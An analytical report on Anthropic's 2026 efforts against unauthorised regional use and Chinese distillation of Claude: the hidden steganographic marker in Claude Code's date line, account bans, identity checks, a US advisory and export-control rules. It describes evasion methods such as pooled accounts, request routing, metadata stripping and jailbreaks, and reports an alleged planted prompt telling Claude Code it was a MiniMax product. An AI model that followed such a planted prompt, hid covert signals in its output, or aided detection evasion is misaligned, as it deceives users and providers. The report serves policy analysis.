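Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and running software on a programmer's own computer. It normally sends requests directly to Anthropic, but users can direct it to another server, as companies with an internal gateway and customers of transfer stations do. From spring 2026, Claude Code added a hidden mark to the prompts of some of these users.

The mark was in the line of the system prompt that gave the date, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The system prompt is background text that the software sends with a request and the user seldom sees. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, Claude Code compared the computer's time zone with Asia/Shanghai and Asia/Urumqi. It also checked the server address against a hidden list, which Noqta (2026) says included Chinese AI laboratories, rival AI companies, unauthorised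 resellers and commercial gateway providers. It recorded the results by making barely visible changes to the date line, including to the apostrophe and the date format.

Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography. Four forms of apostrophe and two date formats, for example, would allow eight different messages. The method suits transfer stations because they usually pass on a customer's prompt for Claude to answer. Anthropic could then have recognised a request from a computer set to Chinese time, even if it came through a pooled account and a router in Ohio.

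Okta's description of the marker as a search for abuse in Asian time zones is too broad. Computers set to Singapore, Taipei or Hong Kong time have different time-zone labels from those in Shanghai, although their clocks show the same hour, so the time-zone test would have missed most Hong Kong users. A record in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026) does not mention that the marker appeared only when Claude Code was directed to a server other than Anthropic's. The record's summary is AI-generated, and the record's explanation refers to a boss's use of AI projections at work, which evidently belongs to another case.

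The better evidence comes from developers who examined the code. An independent developer writing as Thereallo (2026) published part of it on 30 June and confirmed that Anthropic had signed his copy of the program. The date line would have looked normal on his computer, which sent its requests directly to Anthropic. He thought Anthropic was probably looking for resellers, unauthorised gateways and distillation. According to Agentpedia, a second developer reproduced his findings. The Decoder credits a Reddit user with exposing the feature first.

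Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed much of this. Noqta quotes him as calling it "an experiment we launched in March" against account abuse by unauthorised resellers and against distillation, though The Decoder traces the code to a version released on 2 April. Anthropic said it had since developed stronger protections, and it removed the marker in a version published on 2 July. It had not published a detailed explanation of the episode when Malwarebytes, a security company, wrote about it. The public therefore doesn't know how many accounts the software marked or whether Anthropic banned any of them as a result.

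The marker was evidence of a device's settings, but only indirect evidence of its location. An American visitor in Shanghai who used his employer's gateway could have triggered it, and so could a permitted company that used a listed gateway provider to reduce its bills. Being marked would not necessarily have led to a ban.

Most of the anger was about secrecy. The information was modest, since websites can routinely read a visitor's time zone. But programmers let Claude Code read their files and run commands, so they have to trust that it isn't doing things they don't know about. Anthropic could reply that publishing the test would have told resellers what to look for. That justifies keeping the details private, but Anthropic could still have told users that the tool sent signals to detect fraud. It lost the use of the marker within three months anyway, and some customers trusted the company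 less.

### The bans of October 2026

On 1 October, people in Hong Kong began reporting that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts. The *South China Morning Post* covered the closures, and CNews relayed its report. One user had used Claude through a commercial VPN for about six months before Anthropic's safety team emailed him about "suspicious signals", according to iXBT's *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026). Anthropic had announced no new policy on VPNs, and the *Post* concluded that the company was deliberately enforcing its existing regional limits more strictly.

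People in Hong Kong need a VPN or other relay to use Claude, so nearly all the banned users there would have been VPN users, however Anthropic identified them. CNews's report that Anthropic was blocking only people who used VPNs therefore doesn't show that VPN use triggered the bans. A better test would be whether permitted customers with VPNs lost their accounts at the same time. The reports concentrate on Hong Kong and Russia, where Claude is not offered, which suggests that Anthropic was enforcing its location rule, though permitted customers might also have been banned without being reported.

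Russian users lost accounts too. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that some had paid $200 a month and connected from the same foreign IP address for over a year. A check for impossible travel between logins would not have flagged them, so Anthropic probably used other evidence. Its help centre says it may ban an account created from an unsupported region, so a single early login from Moscow might be enough.

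Roman Dushkin told Kommersant that Anthropic's documents also list Russian-language comments in code as a sign of a barred user. If Anthropic uses this sign, it will need others too, because a Russian engineer in Berlin may write the same comments.

Those who published their letters included Yandex's head of e-commerce and a product director for an AI agent at the Russian bank Sber. Both work for Russian companies, so they could not use Claude for their jobs even from a supported country. They are not typical of the hobbyists who lost accounts, but their cases are easier to check than anonymous Reddit posts.

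Several hundred Russian users had already lost access in May, according to Inc. Russia. In October, Anthropic offered banned users a choice between appealing and exporting their conversations before deleting the account. Experts who spoke to Kommersant said appeals rarely succeed. That is weak evidence of unfairness, because an appeal from someone who really was in Moscow should fail. The success rate among people who can prove they live in a supported country would be more useful.

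### The security case and the privacy objection

Anthropic's security argument is strongest when applied to organisations. In its 2025 statement, it warned that companies from unsupported regions could use its models to develop their own AI through distillation and compete with American and allied firms. Its later reports of large account pools give this concern a concrete basis. Identity checks could make such pools harder to build, and bans would be more likely to last if the same person could not open another account.

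An identity check does much less to show where someone is than who they are. Under Anthropic's published rules, a programmer in Shenzhen could pass it with a genuine Chinese passport. Anthropic says it asks for "the minimum information required" to verify identity. Even if so, privacy advocates can fairly ask whether verifying identity is the right way to enforce a rule about location.

Identity checks take less extra privacy from many paying customers, because their bank cards already give Anthropic a name. Handing over a passport and a facial scan is more serious, because a customer can replace a stolen card but not her face. People who hide their address from an abusive former partner or a hostile government may look suspicious because of their VPN, and they have the most to fear from a database that connects their conversations with their passport. People waiting for a replacement document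 may be unable to pass the check, because Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs.

If barred users are rare, most of the people who have to hand over their documents will be innocent. Anthropic's share-listing documents give some idea of how rare barred users are. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

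The figure covers more than regional violations. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, it probably includes AI laboratories that train on Claude's answers. It also measures money rather than accounts, so heavy users count for more. If rule-breakers made up 6 percent of accounts, and a detector caught 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of other accounts, about six in seven flagged accounts would belong to rule-breakers. If each rule-breaker spent ten times as much as an ordinary customer, they would make up only about 0.6 percent of accounts, and fewer than four in ten flagged accounts would belong to them. Most of the passports Persona collected because of the detector would then belong to customers who had done nothing wrong.

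Sergei Yeltsin, the founder of an AI education business, told Kommersant that Anthropic had tolerated VPN users while it needed to increase revenue before its stock-market listing. The filing shows that Anthropic earned a lot from users who broke its rules, but not that it knew about them at the time and chose to ignore them. Anthropic also warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so it now has a financial reason to be lenient despite the security risks.

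Anthropic could answer part of the privacy objection by publishing how many people it checked, how many it banned and how many won their appeals. As of 12 November, it had published no totals for identity checks or account closures.

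## The United States government's response in 2026

Before 2026, American AI companies set their own regional limits with little government involvement. When the government intervened in April 2026, it was mainly concerned with distillation by Chinese companies, and much less with ordinary barred users, such as a programmer in Shenzhen.

### The April memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, principally in China, to distil American frontier models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he accused them of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break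 its own rules, in a coordinated way.

Kratsios acknowledged that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The security association ASIS International reports that he was concerned because they appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, which undermines American companies. He also warned that distillers can deliberately remove safety measures. This is fairly easy because the student model learns only from the answers its developer keeps, and the developer can discard Claude's refusals.

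A model that only looks as good as Claude may win customers, but it is less useful to an army than Claude itself. Even an imperfect copy can be dangerous if it lacks safeguards.

Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A memorandum to federal departments cannot oblige private companies to do anything. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by IAPS, a think tank that favours intervention, called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable. The State Department then sent a worldwide cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. President Trump was due in Beijing the next month to seek economic concessions, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"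 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes, which gave his administration reason both to raise the complaint and to avoid pressing it too hard.

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act a day before the memorandum. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic have told the committee that they detected distillation from China on their platforms.

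Just Security recommends that the government use its existing powers in stages. These include financial sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts a company's access to American technology. Either could punish a company like Moonshot for distilling Claude, but Anthropic would still have to find and close the accounts involved.

### The September advisory

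On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advisory AA26-251A on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

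| Company | When | American models | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, agents |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Coding, mathematics, agents |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service, agents |
| MiniMax | By early 2026 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, reinforcement learning data |
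| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding, reasoning, agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also allege that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, through instructions planted in a prompt, that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1, which were first released in December 2024 and January 2025. The oldest Claude model they name, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 in August 2025. Those models could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1, but the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have contributed to the original versions.

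The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure does leave that out, and DeepSeek's technical report gives it as the cost of the final training run alone. But distilled data is cheap to buy. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3 percent of $5.6 million, and a reseller would charge much less. The larger omissions are DeepSeek's earlier research and the money American companies spent developing the models that supplied the answers.

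"Millions of exchanges" is also a vague and rather low figure, since Anthropic attributes 151 million to Alibaba alone between May and July. The advisory adds more by covering four American developers' models and by putting three agencies' names to the accusation. It is less clear how far those agencies checked the companies' findings. They refer to industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and their point that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches Anthropic's February announcement. They may have confirmed such details from their own intelligence, or they may only have repeated them.

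### Four techniques and the advice on detection

The agencies sorted the techniques using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which already has an entry on resold access, and described four techniques that ATLAS did not cover.

The companies allegedly get around regional limits by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. According to the agencies, StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions evenly among them. The companies also send all their researchers' requests through a central routing system, which chooses an American provider, model and account for each. If a provider blocks one route, the system switches to another.

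Routing helps explain why a single provider sees so little. If a laboratory divides a million requests a day evenly among four providers, with 500 accounts at each, every provider receives 250,000 requests and every account sends 500, as many as one programmer's coding agent could send.

The other two techniques are automatic removal of metadata and systematic cost control. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to Moonshot's senior staff, so removing it hides some of the best evidence of who is sending requests. Cost control means choosing the cheapest route for each request. Many lawful businesses do this too, so it does not identify anyone by itself.

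Some of the prompts asked the model to imagine and describe how it had reached an answer, in an attempt to recover reasoning that the American company had hidden.

The agencies advise companies to compare each subscription's price with how much the account uses. One subscriber seldom uses her whole allowance because she sleeps and goes to meetings, but a group of researchers sharing an account can use nearly all of it every day. The agencies also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for accounts with matching schedules. These checks could also flag a customer who leaves an agent running overnight.

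The agencies also recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers of model access share intelligence. Combining the four providers' records would reveal the million requests in the example. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who would organise the exchange or what legal protection companies would need. A mistake by one company could also lead all of them to refuse the same innocent customer.

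### Silently lowering the quality of answers

The agencies also advise AI companies to secretly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* describes these changes as subtle. According to SecureWorld, a company could reduce the depth of reasoning, give a different but still correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. The agencies recommend secrecy because a distiller who knew about the change would find a way around it.

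They do want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. But a company would first have to recognise them, and an evaluator who sends thousands of similar test questions looks a lot like a distiller.

Suppose a company has 50,000 heavy users, of whom 1,000 are distilling. Its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. If the company gave worse answers to every flagged user, those users would include 900 distillers and 980 legitimate customers.

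Customers who lose an account know that something has gone wrong and can appeal, but those who receive worse answers may conclude that the model is bad, or publish a benchmark result that is wrong. Without complaints to alert it to its errors, the company could also keep making the same errors for years. The Next Web similarly objects that a government body is advising companies to degrade service for people they have proved nothing against.

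The harm to an innocent customer depends on how the company alters its answers. A different correct explanation would do her almost no harm, but shallower reasoning could introduce a fault into her software. A company might therefore make mild changes when it has modest suspicions, and reserve harmful ones for accounts that several independent signals connect to a distiller. It could also tell all customers that it sometimes alters answers, without identifying the accounts. The published advisory has already given heavy users a reason to wonder whether their answers are altered.

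The benefit is also uncertain. Distillers can run the code they collect and check mathematical solutions, so they would probably discard many of the bad answers. The students and programmers who share the account at a transfer station would get worse answers too. Many of them already suspect stations of substituting cheaper models, so they would probably blame the station.

### What "awareness" means

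The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" conventionally means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they allowed for a chance of about 20 to 45 percent that officials did not know.

They presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the practice, SecureWorld notes, but inferred that it was aware. Press reports were less careful. CyberScoop reports that political leaders tacitly encourage the practice without directing it, which is a stronger claim than awareness. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) blames the country in its headline.

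Knowing about a practice, encouraging it and directing it are different degrees of official involvement. A policy or a subsidy might be evidence of encouragement. To show that officials directed the practice, investigators would need something like an instruction, a budget or an official who received the results.

Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company documents and government records, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published policies that support distillation for industrial uses. None of the government documents contained instructions for companies to distil American models. The January policies would also cover a factory that distils a large Chinese model into a smaller one to run on cheaper machines.

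The case that Chinese officials knew of the campaigns is stronger, at least for 2026. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July. Chinese developers have also asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers, according to a person familiar with the discussions. This does not show that officials knew of the campaigns in late 2024, when the agencies believe the campaigns began.

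They could at least have known that Chinese researchers trained models on answers from American models. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. But that project was small and openly published, and they could have known about it without knowing about thousands of fraudulent accounts.

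The distinction affects what the United States can fairly demand. Under international law, a state is usually responsible for a private company's actions if it instructed, directed or controlled them, but not if it only knew about them. On the public evidence, the six companies may have acted with the state's knowledge. The United States can still sanction them, because its sanctions do not require proof that a government gave the orders.

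### China's replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce has also rejected the American claims.

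Officials were more accommodating in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department representatives warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against genuine theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters, so this account comes only from the American side.

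The offer would commit China to little. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique, and American copyright law may give the company no rights in Claude's answers. A Chinese regulator could therefore investigate and conclude that nobody had stolen anything. The complaint about fraudulent accounts and evasion of regional limits is stronger, and none of the reported Chinese replies addressed it.

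### Whether using Claude from abroad is an export

American export controls cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach certain foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of them. When a programmer in Shenzhen sends Claude a question, the model stays on its servers and only text comes back. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over the internet is a service, not an export. By that reasoning, using a hosted model from abroad is not ordinarily an export of the model.

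There are exceptions. An answer containing controlled technical information could itself count as an export. Separate rules restrict Americans from knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence, and sanctions limit services to countries such as Iran. The Commerce Department's directive on two Anthropic models, which ended on 1 July, suggests the department believes it can restrict particular hosted models when it chooses.

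The Biden administration came closest to a general control on frontier models in January 2025. Its rule required authorisation to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule did not restrict use of the models, so anyone could still have sent them questions. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider framework, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

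The 2026 rules focus on chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. The importer has to vet its own customers so that banned users cannot reach the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company in China is therefore responsible for much of the checking.

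A broader rule took effect on 19 November, targeting overseas data centres that rent computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing capacity, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Above that threshold, anyone who knowingly supplies the data centre with controlled chips needs a licence. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the data centre starts renting them out in this way.

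Earlier rules arguably did not cover this kind of rental, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The new rule sets no general limits on sending questions to a model that an American company hosts.

Under US export controls, BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies in the listed countries own or control them. A refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before selling. AI companies have no equivalent duty to find out who owns a customer in Singapore. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, but had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

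Congress has considered going further.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips much as it controls shipments | Passed the House in January, not yet the Senate on 17 November |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department | Introduced in June |
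| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | List those responsible for distillation campaigns and authorise sanctions | Advanced in committee in April |

The Remote Access Security Act would change the legal position most. Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced it, told Congress that controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia warned customers that the bill could expose them to legal action, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The Commerce Department's rules would probably determine whether a conversation with Claude counted as remote access to the chips it runs on. If it counted, AI companies could face penalties for serving the programmer in Shenzhen, and would have a strong reason to ask many more customers for documents.

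The Cloud Security Act is much weaker because reporting would be voluntary. Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes the bill's Democratic sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, as saying it gives companies the legal clarity to report bad actors. That clarity might help with the intelligence sharing that the September advisory recommends.

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, though several of these proposals have support in both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter export controls to the annual defence bill, which would be a faster route.

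### Evidence of effect in November

On 26 November, Reuters reported that American measures were slowing two Chinese AI companies. The article, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), covered the new chip rule and AI companies' efforts to stop distillation.

| Company | Reported effect | Reported cause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
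| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Partly better safeguards against distillation | Had happened by 26 November |
| Z.AI | Release could slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | Chip rule | Forecast |
| Moonshot | Gap between major releases could grow from 6 months to 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas computing power | Forecast |

The chip rule had been in force for only a week, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule can therefore hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. Tighter limits on access to American models are a more plausible cause, especially since the American agencies accuse Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

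The evidence that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 is still thin, since it comes from one anonymous person who attributed the delay to them only partly. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4, and a jump of that size can easily cause delays by itself. People close to Z.AI may also prefer to blame American companies for its own engineering problems. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and claims that it matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but outside testers would need to confirm that.

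Even if the safeguards caused the delay, that would not show that location checks work, because by November Anthropic was also tracing groups of accounts, asking for identity documents and showing summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. Any of these measures could have hurt Z.AI, and the Reuters report does not separate their effects.

Z.AI may also have kept the answers it had collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. A company that loses access can keep training on its old data, so losing access probably slows it most when it wants to copy the abilities of a newer American model.

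Sources disagree about how much such delays matter. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The chip rule may eventually have the larger effect. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If development time were inversely proportional to computing power, a company that lost a quarter of its computing power would need eight months for work that used to take six. Moonshot's forecast of 12 months would imply losing half,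 so Moonshot may depend on overseas data centres more than most companies do.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Washington and the American laboratories are tightening their restrictions at the same time. From 2027 it will therefore be harder to tell which of them caused a Chinese model's delay. The months before 19 November are better for judging what the laboratories achieved by themselves, and Z.AI's delay is the clearest reported case from that period.
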